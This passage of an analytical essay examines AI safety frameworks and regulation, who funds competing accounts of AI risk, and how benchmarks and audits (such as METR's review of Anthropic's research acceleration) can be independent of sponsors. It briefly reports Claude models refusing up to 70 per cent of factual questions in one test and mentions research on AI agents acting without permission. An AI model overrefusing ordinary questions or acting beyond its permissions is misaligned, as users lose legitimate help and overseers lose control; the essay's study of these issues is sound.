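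### How the family compares with *Pandas*

The origins of these frameworks are mostly documented in public. Anthropic credited ARC Evals, METR marked its edit, and Anthropic keeps old versions of its framework online. The record is thinnest for Version 3.0, the most important revision. Anthropic supplied no marked-up comparison, and in its changelog it only calls the new text "a comprehensive rewrite" and refers readers to the announcement, where it explains its reasons at length.

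The publisher of *Pandas* changed a word and kept the definition, and Anthropic did the reverse. It has kept the title "Responsible Scaling Policy" since 2023 but removed the commitment it once considered most notable. It has also kept the term "catastrophic risk" but changed its meaning from thousands of deaths to harms "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". Someone checking only for new vocabulary would have missed both changes.

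This can mislead people in a similar way to relabelling, though it is not the same thing. A customer or legislator who remembers the 2023 policy may assume that a document with the same title still promises a pause. Anthropic reduced that risk by announcing the change, whereas the publisher of *Pandas* never announced its own.

Several of the changes followed events that gave Anthropic a motive, just as the *Edwards* ruling gave the textbook's publisher one. The Dover procedure then requires testing the other explanations. If ambiguity had been the main reason for dropping the threshold for AI research, the replacement should have been clearer. But Anthropic had to revise the replacement twice in five months and admitted that it had "proven difficult to operationalize", so ambiguity explains little of the decision to drop the original threshold.

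The collective action argument better explains why Anthropic kept the protections it already had and withdrew from expensive future ones that competitors might not match. But a company that only wanted to save money and keep up with its rivals would have made the same choice. The best evidence against that motive is that Anthropic took on new duties to publish its assessments and, in some cases, have outsiders review them. Motive is therefore less certain here than in Dover, where the publisher's explanation did not fit its own drafts.

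### Captured regulators, or proven practice made binding

The state laws can be read as adopting a standard that companies wrote. Under SB 53, a developer chooses its own thresholds, and the state mainly checks whether the developer follows its own framework. A promise to pause would bind a developer only until it published a revised framework. Legislators kept the requirements that leading companies were already meeting, but not the bans on releasing unreasonably dangerous models.

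The other reading is that legislators did what ARC Evals had recommended. Companies tried the policies first, found out which parts worked, and gave lawmakers something practical to enforce. Anthropic found that its third-level safeguards were feasible at a reasonable cost, but it might equally have found that they were not. If a legislature had made the untested higher levels compulsory, it could have required security that RAND considered impossible. A company that breaks its promises now risks a fine as well as damage to its reputation.

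Relying on "proven practice" is a problem because companies decide what to try. They had tested thresholds, evaluations and filters against biological weapons for about two years before California acted. None of the published policies had yet forced a company to stop, so nobody could say whether a compulsory pause worked. Legislators who adopt only what companies have proved will therefore tend to leave out the measures companies are least willing to take, even if the industry has not captured those legislators.

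A better test for capture is whether legislators went beyond what the companies had already adopted. California defined catastrophe far more broadly than Anthropic did and protected employees who report dangers. Under the EU Code, signatories must not proceed when risks are unacceptable, although they can choose the criteria. These additions make it unlikely that legislators simply copied the companies' frameworks.

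Amodei's position supports the same conclusion. He wants any federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states can go further in most areas, and he does not want compliance to protect companies from liability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees on both points, although he considers Anthropic's safety practices "woefully inadequate". A company hoping to use federal law to block stricter state rules would ask for a ceiling. A floor could still suit Anthropic if it already meets the requirements and its competitors would have to spend money to meet them.

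The missing bans are the strongest evidence for capture. But comparing the texts shows only that the bans disappeared between versions. It can't show whether the governors removed them because companies asked, because they feared losing an industry to other states, or because they thought the bans were too vague to enforce.

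## Who funds the competing accounts of AI risk

The bans that disappeared from the state laws suggest that AI companies may have persuaded lawmakers to regulate less. In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist and the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of persuading them to regulate too much. He wrote on X that the company was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. Regulatory capture means that an industry controls the rules that are supposed to restrain it.

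People on every side of the debate about AI risk challenge opposing views by pointing to where they came from or who funded them. Some think developers talk about extinction to sell products or get favourable rules. Others trace the idea of extinction risk to eugenics, or to rich philanthropists who paid to spread it. People who favour regulation reply that investors are paying for the case against regulation. Each argument may reveal somebody's motive without settling whether AI is dangerous.

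### Fear as a sales pitch

Sacks was responding to an essay by Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy. *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target* (Lee, 2025) reports that Clark wrote of being "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading. 404 Media quotes his description of AI as "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". Sacks blamed Anthropic for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups. The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reports that Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas.

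Critics who want companies to face more scrutiny make a different version of the charge. The AI Now Institute argues that companies' promises of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual task, are "tilting the scales" in debates about what AI is doing to society. *The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025) summarises a paper in which the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argue that companies present AGI as a safety problem so they can pose as humanity's protectors while building unsafe products.

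Sacks thinks fear of AI risk leads to too much regulation, while Gebru and Torres think it helps companies avoid accountability. Each could be right about some companies, but they can't both be right about the overall effect.

Anthropic denies acting in its own interest. In February it wrote that effective rules mean "more scrutiny of companies like ours, not less", and that transparency rules should cover only the developers of the most powerful models (Anthropic, 2026). That limit would exempt most of the startups Sacks wanted to protect. But a company can still gain from rules that burden its rivals more than itself.

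A draft federal bill from Anthropic that leaked in October 2026 is better evidence of what the company wants than Clark's fears are. Mowshowitz (2026) judged it "not clearly superior to passing nothing" in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, because it would have overridden so much state law. This supports the suspicion that Anthropic seeks rules that suit it. It fits Sacks's version less well, since a company trying to stir up state regulation would be unlikely to draft a bill overriding that regulation, unless it wanted the state laws mainly to push Congress into acting.

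Anthropic's stake is a reason to discount its warnings, but not a reason to conclude that AI is safe.

Some warnings harm the speaker's own interests, which makes them more like admissions against interest. Geoffrey Hinton, who helped to invent the methods behind modern AI, left Google in 2023 and began warning publicly about the technology. Clark's essay lost Anthropic some goodwill in the White House, but it is hard to find any lasting harm to the business. Anthropic raised more than $81 billion when it went public in November 2026, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*. Its warnings evidently did not deter investors, and may even have convinced some that its models were powerful. Hinton's warning should therefore count for more than Clark's.

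The worry also did not originate in marketing. In a 1951 lecture, the mathematician Alan Turing said that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control", and cited Samuel Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon* for the idea. In 1960 Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, warned in *Science* that a machine might pursue the purpose people had given it instead of the one they really wanted. The statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent" machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

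None of the three had an AI product to sell. Their writings do not explain why companies repeat the warning today, and an old worry can still be mistaken.

### The argument from eugenics

Gebru and Torres trace the idea much further back. They coined "TESCREAL" for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to use technology to take humans beyond their natural limits. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good with their money and time, and longtermists give great moral weight to the distant future.

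Gebru and Torres argue that all seven movements "have a common genealogy going back to first-wave eugenics". In their account, the first eugenicists, starting with Francis Galton in the nineteenth century, wanted to improve the human stock by controlling who had children. A second wave began in the 1990s, when genetic engineering seemed to make improvement possible within a single generation. Twentieth-century eugenicists developed transhumanism, to which the other six movements are closely connected. Gebru and Torres also find the same people in several of the movements, a shared belief in a coming utopia or apocalypse, and a preoccupation with IQ that they trace to the early eugenicists.

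They drew on writings by leading figures, investigative reporting on who funds whom, and histories of eugenics. This is an argument from lineage, in the terms used for *Of Pandas and People*. Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a discussion between the two, appeared in a series on modern eugenics subtitled "New Names, Old Ideas".

The main test for relabelling is whether the old definition is kept under a new name, and the warning about AI fails it. Galton's followers wanted to control human reproduction. The claim that people could lose control of a powerful machine concerns neither reproduction nor heredity, and nobody could produce it by replacing a few words in a eugenics textbook. Transhumanism is closer to eugenics because both movements set out to improve human beings, although most transhumanists would leave the choice to individuals.

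Gebru and Torres mainly criticize the ambition to build AGI. According to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, from DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, their paper examines what motivates that ambition. They accept that many people working towards AGI do not hold TESCREAL views. If they are right, they have explained part of the industry's motive for building AGI, but AGI could still be extremely dangerous.

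The family of ideas they describe is also too broad to explain why some people fear AI and others don't. They name Marc Andreessen, Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn among its wealthy supporters, but Andreessen pays for campaigns against strict AI regulation, while Moskovitz and Tallinn have paid for research into AI's dangers.

Critics of the AI safety movement make a related point about social class. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) describes their view that elites worry about extinction because AI is unlikely to hurt them in other ways. That may explain which danger wealthy people notice first, but extinction would affect everyone.

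The history gives readers a reason to check whose interests the safety movement leaves out. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a paper on anti-Blackness that builds on Gebru and Torres, argues that the if-then rules in safety policies do not include harms to Black people among the triggers that require a company to act. This is largely true, since neither Anthropic's first policy nor the final EU Code made bias or discrimination one of its core risks.

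Another of Gebru and Torres's criticisms also stands without the history of eugenics. They argue that nobody can properly test a system meant to do everything, because nobody can say in advance what it should and should not be used for.

### Philanthropy and the number of worried experts

AlgorithmWatch reports in *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) that Open Philanthropy, a funder with close ties to effective altruism, has directed $336 million to research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend). It also mentions grants from OpenAI and a British government programme. AlgorithmWatch fears that spending on this scale makes superintelligence seem more urgent than problems such as democratic governance.

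The donors are known to fund research on AI's dangers because they fear AI, much as people who fear cancer fund cancer research. They have less to gain financially than developers do, but they may still prefer researchers who share their beliefs. *Whose Safety?* describes the field as a community with "shared methods, and overlapping funding networks".

Funding mainly affects how much weight to give the number of researchers who agree. If a hundred researchers depend on the same few funders, their agreement that AI is dangerous is much weaker evidence than a hundred independent opinions. Someone who doubted the danger might never have applied for a grant, or might have failed to get one.

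Funding could also explain why few scholars have argued against taking the risk of extinction from AI seriously. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) notes that hardly any scholarly work develops that case rigorously, so the paper had to take its arguments from the popular media. The case may be hard to make, but if donors paid far more people to study the danger than to question it, the shortage of scholarly work is weaker evidence against the case than it seems, just as a shortage of published negative trials does not show that a drug works.

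One of those popular arguments, which the paper calls the Distraction Argument, is that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI already causes. AlgorithmWatch's complaint is an example. If it is correct, society has its priorities wrong, but the danger could still be real.

The money also paid for experiments, many of which other researchers can repeat without trusting the funder. Anyone who discounts alignment research because of its donors should also ask who funds its critics, since AlgorithmWatch and DAIR are nonprofits that need donors too.

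### Political money on both sides

In August 2025, investors and technology executives launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs. These are American political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Fortune (2025) reported that the network had $100 million and would support politicians friendly to AI and follow Sacks's approach to regulation. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the network wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards.

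Super PACs have to report their donors to the Federal Election Commission, so outsiders can check where much of the money comes from. Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) shows that its main committee received $25 million from January to March 2026, all of it from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, plus about $225,000 in bank interest. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026), which adds up the filings since the launch, shows that four people provided $75 million of the $75.5 million the committee had raised by the end of March.

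Anthropic announced in July 2026 that it had doubled its support for Public First Action, the nonprofit in the rival network. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive has also given money personally.

| Donor | Recipient | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of Andreessen Horowitz | Leading the Future | $50 million by March 2026 | Transformer |
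| Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI, and Anna Brockman | Leading the Future | $25 million by March 2026 | Transformer |
| Anthropic | Public First Action | $40 million by July 2026 | Anthropic |
| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | Public First | $1 million | Sledge |

Both networks have announced totals that are harder to check. Leading the Future claimed in April that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million (Axios, *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*, 2026). That is nearly twice what the main committee had reported. The affiliates include other super PACs and an advocacy group, Build American AI. Public First Action said in June that it had raised more than $80 million (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). Anthropic had given a quarter of that by then. American law does not generally require a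 nonprofit of this kind to name its donors, so the public may never learn who gave the rest.

Anthropic says that nobody may use its $40 million to influence an election. The condition is weaker than it seems, because a group that uses Anthropic's money for public education can spend more of its other donations on campaigns.

Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) estimates that AI developers, investors and executives gave more than $180 million to political groups before the 2026 elections. It objects to all of these donations because the money came from so few people. The Center has a cause of its own, limiting political spending, but it judges the OpenAI and Anthropic networks by the same standard.

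The donors' motives are fairly clear, since Brockman and the investors stand to lose money if regulation slows AI companies down. That interest is a good reason to distrust an advertisement that gives no evidence. But whether different laws in fifty states would stifle useful work depends on the cost of complying with them, which we can't learn from a list of donors.

The filings are also some evidence against the theory that developers warn of disaster to get favourable rules. If such warnings helped developers in general, we would expect OpenAI's president to fund them too, but he is funding a campaign against strict regulation. Rules might still favour Anthropic, so critics need to say which company would gain and from which rule.

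A reader who dismisses Clark's warning because Anthropic has a stake should be equally wary of Sacks's accusation. Venture capitalists make money from the startups he said regulation was damaging, and Leading the Future's founders shared his position. The accusation could still be right, and the leaked bill is stronger evidence for part of it than any fact about Sacks is against it.

Spending more did not guarantee a win for either network. The largest contest was a Democratic congressional primary in New York in June 2026, in which Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's RAISE Act, was a candidate. According to Stan, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

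### A statement signed by opponents

If every side has funders, agreement between sides that want different things might seem more trustworthy. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, published online on 18 November 2026, a day before Anthropic's shares began trading, is a test case. Its signatories declare that Anthropic warns about AI that improves itself "yet races to build it first", that it uses its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff, and that it "is not a safe AI company".

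The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit that works to reduce the risks of AI, organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The center's executive director, Dan Hendrycks, said that the signatories "disagree on almost everything" (Constantin, 2026, *‘Not a safe AI company’*). The list on the statement's website supports this. It includes Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could kill everyone, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. It also includes Torres, listed as an "Anti-TESCREAL Activist", who has spent years criticising the circles Soares belongs to.

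A shared ideology or funder is unlikely to explain why Torres and Soares reached the same view. The charge therefore can't be dismissed as a product of effective altruist money.

The signatories want different futures for AI, but their interests do not necessarily conflict on the question they signed about, because all of them might be glad to see Anthropic lose influence. Soares thinks nobody should be building such systems, Verdon opposes the kind of regulation Anthropic supports, and another signatory, Igor Babuschkin, runs an AI company and co-founded xAI, one of Anthropic's competitors.

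Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a company is unsafe. A critic who already dislikes the company would sign a statement calling it unsafe 80 per cent of the time if it were unsafe, and 40 per cent of the time if it were safe. The critic's signature has a likelihood ratio of 2 and raises the reader's belief to 67 per cent. A second critic with the same habits, judging independently, raises it to 80 per cent. An ally of the company would sign much less often, say 20 per cent of the time if it were unsafe and 1 per cent if it were safe. The ally's signature has a ratio of 20, which makes it stronger evidence than the signatures of four independent critics. Nobody on the website's list gives Anthropic as an affiliation.

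The statement had more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks. That total is hard to interpret without knowing how many people considered signing and decided not to. The same problem arises when a sponsor publishes only its passing results.

The wording also makes it easier for people to sign while disagreeing about what Anthropic did wrong. The signatories accuse the company of having "lobbied for self-serving regulation". Verdon could take this to mean that Anthropic wants rules that hold back its rivals. The Center for AI Safety makes nearly the opposite complaint in its own announcement, that Anthropic lobbied to weaken safety bills.

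Readers can check some of the charges without relying on the signatories. Anthropic's own policy confirms that the company weakened its pledge to pause in February 2026, so the company and its accusers agree about the central fact despite their opposed interests. But the signatories also claim that Anthropic weakened its pledges "quietly", which is unfair to the February change because Anthropic announced it publicly.

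The Center's account of its own role also varies. In its press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), the Center for AI Safety wrote that it "joined a rare coalition" in signing the statement, but in its newsletter six days later it wrote that it had led the effort. Its role was hardly a secret, since the contact addresses on the statement's website belong to the Center and journalists identified it as the organiser within a day. Still, someone who read only the opening of the press release could think the coalition had formed by itself.

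### The Remote Labor Index

Nine days before the statement appeared, Anthropic had advertised its new model, Claude Fable 5.2, with its score on the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark that the Center for AI Safety helped to create. The Center and Scale AI, a company that supplies data to AI developers, introduced the benchmark in October 2025. In the test, which Mazeika and colleagues describe in a paper of the same name, AI agents attempt real freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, and human judges decide whether each result is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent at the time succeeded on 2.5 per cent of the projects. Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Fable 5.2 and about 21 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

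Anthropic's critics made this test, and they had no obvious reason to choose projects that suited Claude. That may justify trusting the score more, because it removes one of the worries about benchmarks that developers write or pay for.

A high score on the index helps both Anthropic and the Center. Anthropic can use it to sell its model, and the Center can use it to argue that AI is advancing dangerously fast. The index measures how useful an agent is, not how safe, so both can cite a high score without changing their views of each other.

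The 2.5 per cent score from 2025 is more persuasive in this respect, because the Center published it even though it made AI look far from able to replace people. The most useful confirmation of the recent score would come from somebody who hoped it was wrong. For example, an investor betting against AI companies could pay new judges to grade the same work without telling them which pieces came from a model.

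## What makes a standard independent of its sponsor

Judge Jones found that intelligent design "cannot uncouple itself" from its creationist past, but he did not have to decide what a successful separation would look like. Other American judges have faced that question, because governments often replace a policy that is in legal trouble with a similar one, and judges must then decide whether the motives behind the old policy still count against the new one. An AI developer that wants outsiders to trust a test it paid for has much the same problem.

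### Three displays in Kentucky

In 1999 two Kentucky counties hung large framed copies of the Ten Commandments in their courthouses, and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued. Within a month the counties added other documents with religious themes, such as the national motto "In God We Trust". A federal judge ordered the expanded display down. The counties then changed lawyers and put up a third display, "The Foundations of American Law and Government", in which the Commandments were the same size as Magna Carta, the Bill of Rights and six other items.

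In *McCreary County v. ACLU of Kentucky* (2005), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 against the third display. The counties wanted the justices to consider only their latest stated purpose. Justice David Souter replied that "the world is not made brand new every morning". The third display quoted more of the Commandments' religious language than the earlier two had, and the counties had put it up without repealing the resolutions behind the second.

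Souter accepted the odd consequence that, under this reasoning, a county with no such history might lawfully hang the same documents. He also wrote that the counties' past did not "forever taint" anything they did on the subject. *McCreary* relied on the purpose requirement of the Lemon test, which the Supreme Court has since abandoned, so it is now a weaker guide to religious displays. But its method of reading a new version in light of earlier ones doesn't depend on religion.

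### Voting maps, a travel ban and split juries

The Court was more forgiving in *Abbott v. Perez* (2018). Texas had drawn voting districts in 2011 that a federal court found discriminatory. Another court drew temporary maps for the 2012 elections, and in 2013 the legislature adopted those maps with small changes. A lower court held that Texas had failed to remove the "taint" of 2011. Justice Samuel Alito, writing for a 5–4 majority, said this put the burden of proof on the wrong side. Quoting an older case, he wrote that past discrimination does not condemn a later law "in the manner of original sin". The challengers had to show what the 2013 legislature intended, and the motives of 2011 counted only as evidence of that intent.

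A day later, in *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), the Court upheld the third version of President Donald Trump's restrictions on travel from several countries, most of them mainly Muslim. Trump had issued all three versions and had called for a ban on Muslims. But the third followed a review by government agencies, and the majority asked only whether a reason independent of religious hostility could explain it. That test is easy to pass, partly because the Court defers to presidents on immigration.

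*Ramos v. Louisiana* (2020) concerned a rule that let juries convict by ten votes to two. Louisiana had introduced split verdicts at a convention in 1898, where a committee chairman described the aim as establishing white supremacy. New delegates adopted a revised version in the 1970s. Alito thought this made the original motive irrelevant. Justice Sonia Sotomayor disagreed, because nobody had confronted the history when they readopted the rule. She suggested that a readopted law might be free of the taint if the legislature "actually confronts a law's tawdry past".

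The Supreme Court would have struck down the rule even without this history. Justice Neil Gorsuch's main ground was that the Sixth Amendment requires unanimous verdicts in serious criminal trials, so a state that allowed split verdicts for good reasons would violate it too.

W. Kerrel Murray's article "Discriminatory Taint" (*Harvard Law Review*, 2022) addresses the uncertainty that these cases left. Murray separates two matters that judges often run together. One is whether a later policy really descends from a discriminatory one, especially if both its design and its designers have changed. The other is whether that descent condemns the policy permanently or its new makers can escape the past. The cases suggest four conditions for an escape:

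- Changed content. The Kentucky counties rearranged their display but kept its religious core.
- New decision-makers. These help less than one might expect, because new people can readopt an old rule without thinking about it, as Louisiana's delegates did.
- An acknowledged past. The new makers know why their predecessors acted, and say why they are keeping or changing the result.
- A reason that stands alone. Someone who knew nothing of the predecessor could still defend the policy.

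These conditions concern whether a government may keep a policy. For an AI test, the closest equivalent to an independent reason is a result that outsiders can check without trusting the sponsor. Replacing the decision-makers changes who controls the test in future, but it does not correct a bad question already in it.

### Two benchmarks whose authors disclose their interests

Acknowledging a conflict is the cheapest of the four conditions to meet, and two benchmark papers from 2026 do it unusually well.

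Stenstrom, Vasantharajan and Sathianathan (2026), in *IB²*, ranked eleven AI systems on 128 office tasks involving spreadsheets, charts, documents and databases. All three work for Iterate.ai, which sells AI systems to businesses and competes with some of the companies they ranked. They left Iterate's products out of the ranking but say that this doesn't solve the problem and that the conflict "cannot be mitigated by design". They explain that Iterate built the tasks while testing its own systems, so the tasks may reflect what its products are good at.

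*AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026) tested 28 models on 142 questions about the rules Australian doctors must follow, such as which medicines the government subsidises. Epstein is a general practitioner who had no outside funding but runs a consultancy that could sell advice on clinical AI. Epstein also discloses a subtler interest, which is that the project would continue only if the results showed the leading model failed.

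Neither disclosure makes a score more accurate. What it does is tell readers where to look, and in both papers they will find something.

### Sealed answers

Keeping questions and answers secret stops a developer from training on them, which is why Epoch AI kept the solutions to 50 FrontierMath problems from OpenAI. It also means that people must trust whoever holds the secret instead of the developer. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) favours secret tests but points out that a private benchmark leaves its curator in sole control of access, updates and scoring.

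A curator can also make a secret test unfair by choosing questions that some models are known to fail. Wohnig and colleagues give the example of Humanity's Last Exam, whose organisers kept only questions that five chosen models had failed. Those five are at a disadvantage against any newer model of equal ability, even if the answers stay secret.

A benchmark's answer key can also be wrong. One of Epstein's questions is about how long an Aboriginal teenager should take preventive medicine after acute rheumatic fever. The answer key came from a 2017 article, but the national guideline had changed in 2020. Nineteen of the 28 models were marked wrong for giving the current answer, and eight were marked right for giving the old one. Epstein found the mistake, even though this was one of 30 questions that Epstein had made public for anyone to check. The other 112 questions are secret and no independent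 clinician has reviewed their answers, so outsiders cannot check them for similar errors.

Test questions also become less secret as they are used. Epstein sent all 142 questions to three Anthropic models through an ordinary subscription that gave no control over data collection, and acknowledges that they may no longer be secret from the company. Iterate had set aside unseen tasks but used all of them for the published ranking. Four of its seven task groups turned out to be too easy to separate the best systems, and it had no unseen tasks left to confirm this.

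Part of the trust problem has a technical solution. Wohnig and colleagues propose that curators publish hashes of the questions and answers before the test and later reveal a random sample of questions, so that others can confirm nobody altered them. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and changing even one character of the file changes the string. Publishing hashes would catch a curator who changed an answer after seeing the results, but it would not have caught the rheumatic fever answer, which was wrong from the start.

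### Advance registration and publication of every run

Epstein wrote down a decision rule on 10 July 2026, before testing any model. Models would fail if the whole 95 per cent confidence interval for the leading model's score was below 90 per cent, and pass if it was all above. If the interval included 90 per cent, the test would need more questions.

In the first round, the leading model's interval was entirely below the threshold. By September newer models had done much better, and Epstein raised the threshold to 95 per cent after seeing those results. The stated reason was that one wrong answer in ten is too many for rules that decide who gets a subsidised drug or a vaccine. But the change also made it easier to reach the verdict that would keep the project going.

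Moving the threshold did not change the verdict, because GPT-6 Astra Pro scored 92.7 per cent, with an interval from 87.1 to 96.0 that crosses both thresholds. Registration did not stop Epstein from making the change, but it kept the original threshold on record, so anyone could check whether the change had affected the verdict. However, the rule set no maximum number of questions, so researchers could keep adding them until they got the result they wanted.

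Iterate resisted a similar temptation to change its weights after finding that more than half of its task groups were too easy. It kept the registered weights because changing them at that point would have let the researchers influence the ranking. As a result, the ranking depends heavily on the remaining groups.

Publishing every run spares readers from guessing what the sponsor left out. Iterate's record of its runs includes tests of one open-weight model through three hosting companies. The model scored 26 out of 100 through the first, which accepted only four images at a time when some tasks needed thirteen, 62 through the second, which cut off long answers, and 68 through the third. Anyone who published just one of these scores under the model's name would have reported a real result but hidden how much the scores varied between hosting companies.

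Even in that record, Stenstrom and colleagues leave the third hosting company unnamed because its terms of service forbid customers to benchmark it.

Publishing everything also conflicts with keeping test answers secret. Epstein offers the code and the 30 public questions on request but withholds the raw results, which would reveal parts of the secret questions. Wohnig and colleagues propose replacing some questions in every round and publishing the retired ones. Readers would then get the complete evidence late, which is good enough for judging a curator's record but not for deciding whether to release a model next week.

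### Rivals testing each other's models

In the summer of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models, with some safeguards switched off, and published the results in August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 behaved as well as or better than its own models in most of its tests of alignment, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely to help with harmful requests. OpenAI found that Claude models refused to answer up to 70 per cent of questions in one test of factual accuracy. OpenAI's own reasoning models refused far less often and made more mistakes.

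Having Anthropic and OpenAI test each other's models removed the most obvious conflict of interest, because neither company gained by praising its competitor's product. The most believable findings are those that favoured the other company, such as Anthropic's praise for o3. Criticism of a rival should still be discounted, because the evaluator could benefit from it.

Several problems remained when Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models. Anthropic had developed its tests partly by looking for faults in Claude, which it could then train away, so the same tests might make a rival's model look worse than it is. Each company knew that the other was testing its models at the same time, which gave both a reason to be lenient. They also share an interest in convincing governments that the industry can check itself. The arrangement was also voluntary, and at about the same time Anthropic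 cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude in a commercial dispute, though it promised to keep access open for safety testing.

### Handing the test to an outside steward

Epstein proposes that regulators treat an AI model as an ingredient of a medical product and set a minimum score for it, much as Australia permits only listed ingredients in some medicines. Epstein acknowledges that AusClinBench is not ready for this. It would need independent clinicians to review the answers, a threshold set before anyone knows the results, and a separate body to hold the secret questions and retest models as the rules change.

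Such a body would supply the new decision-makers and stop the founder from moving thresholds or choosing which models to test. But if it inherited the questions unchanged, it would be in the same position as Louisiana's delegates in the 1970s, who were new people in charge of an old rule. It would have to review the questions, and preferably replace many of them, before the transfer made the benchmark much more independent.

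Stenstrom and colleagues go further. They think the next step for their own work is to apply their procedure to somebody else's public questions rather than build a bigger private set. Iterate would then have no influence over the questions, and readers could judge the procedure separately from the company that invented it.

Wohnig and colleagues want to spread control among many people, who would write questions, review one another's work and lose standing if they cheated. They are also promoting their own product, a prototype they built called PeerBench. Any steward needs money, and if most of it comes from the companies being tested, the problem of sponsorship remains in a milder form.

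### METR's access to Anthropic

An outside auditor can examine what a company never publishes. The most thorough example so far is METR's work on whether AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. METR is the nonprofit that helped write the first safety frameworks.

METR's staff worked on the question from 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models and was not given the chance.

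METR compared Anthropic's recent progress with its pace between March 2024 and October 2025:

| What METR estimated | Multiple of the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Benchmark trend, main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Benchmark trend, other reasonable choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Benchmark trend, with other developers' models included | 1.4 |
| Overall judgement, using all the evidence | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

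Most of the team agreed with the overall judgement. METR attributed roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, and called that figure a guess.

Access made the biggest difference to METR's reading of an earlier document, Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". By then, doubling the rate of progress was a threshold in Anthropic's own policy. METR also saw the private version. Brinsa reports that the central estimate there was just below two and that Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in that version.

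According to Brinsa, METR suggested that it would have been more informative to describe the speed-up as roughly two than as less than two. The public sentence may have been literally true, since 1.97 is less than 2 and Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. But it gave readers a firm answer, although the answer in the private version was uncertain. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

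Outsiders needed the other version of the report to discover this, just as Barbara Forrest needed the drafts of *Of Pandas and People*. Forrest, however, could quote the drafts in open court. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's account, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses at the top that the company removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the material could help other developers move faster.

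That reason is believable, because a description of what speeds up research is valuable to competitors. But a company could give the same reason to hide something embarrassing, and readers couldn't tell which was true. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish, who is responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

METR had negotiated one protection, the right to tell readers whether Anthropic had removed anything and whether METR's conclusions depended on the missing material. Readers therefore know about the gaps, which they wouldn't if a sponsor had quietly dropped two failed tests. They still have to trust METR's judgement far more than they would if they could see the evidence.

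Redaction on this scale is not inevitable. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined the risk of AI agents acting without permission inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Apart from exceptions noted in the text, none of the companies withheld anything important to the report's conclusions. But the speed of a company's research may be a more sensitive subject than this risk.

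### METR's own independence

METR is funded mainly by donations. Its supporters include the Audacious Project, Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts and the British government's AI Security Institute, and it earns a little from a contract with the European AI Office. It takes no money from AI companies and cannot accept donations from employees of the leading ones. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, once described a looser policy in a fundraising post, which left METR open to gifts from some of those employees.

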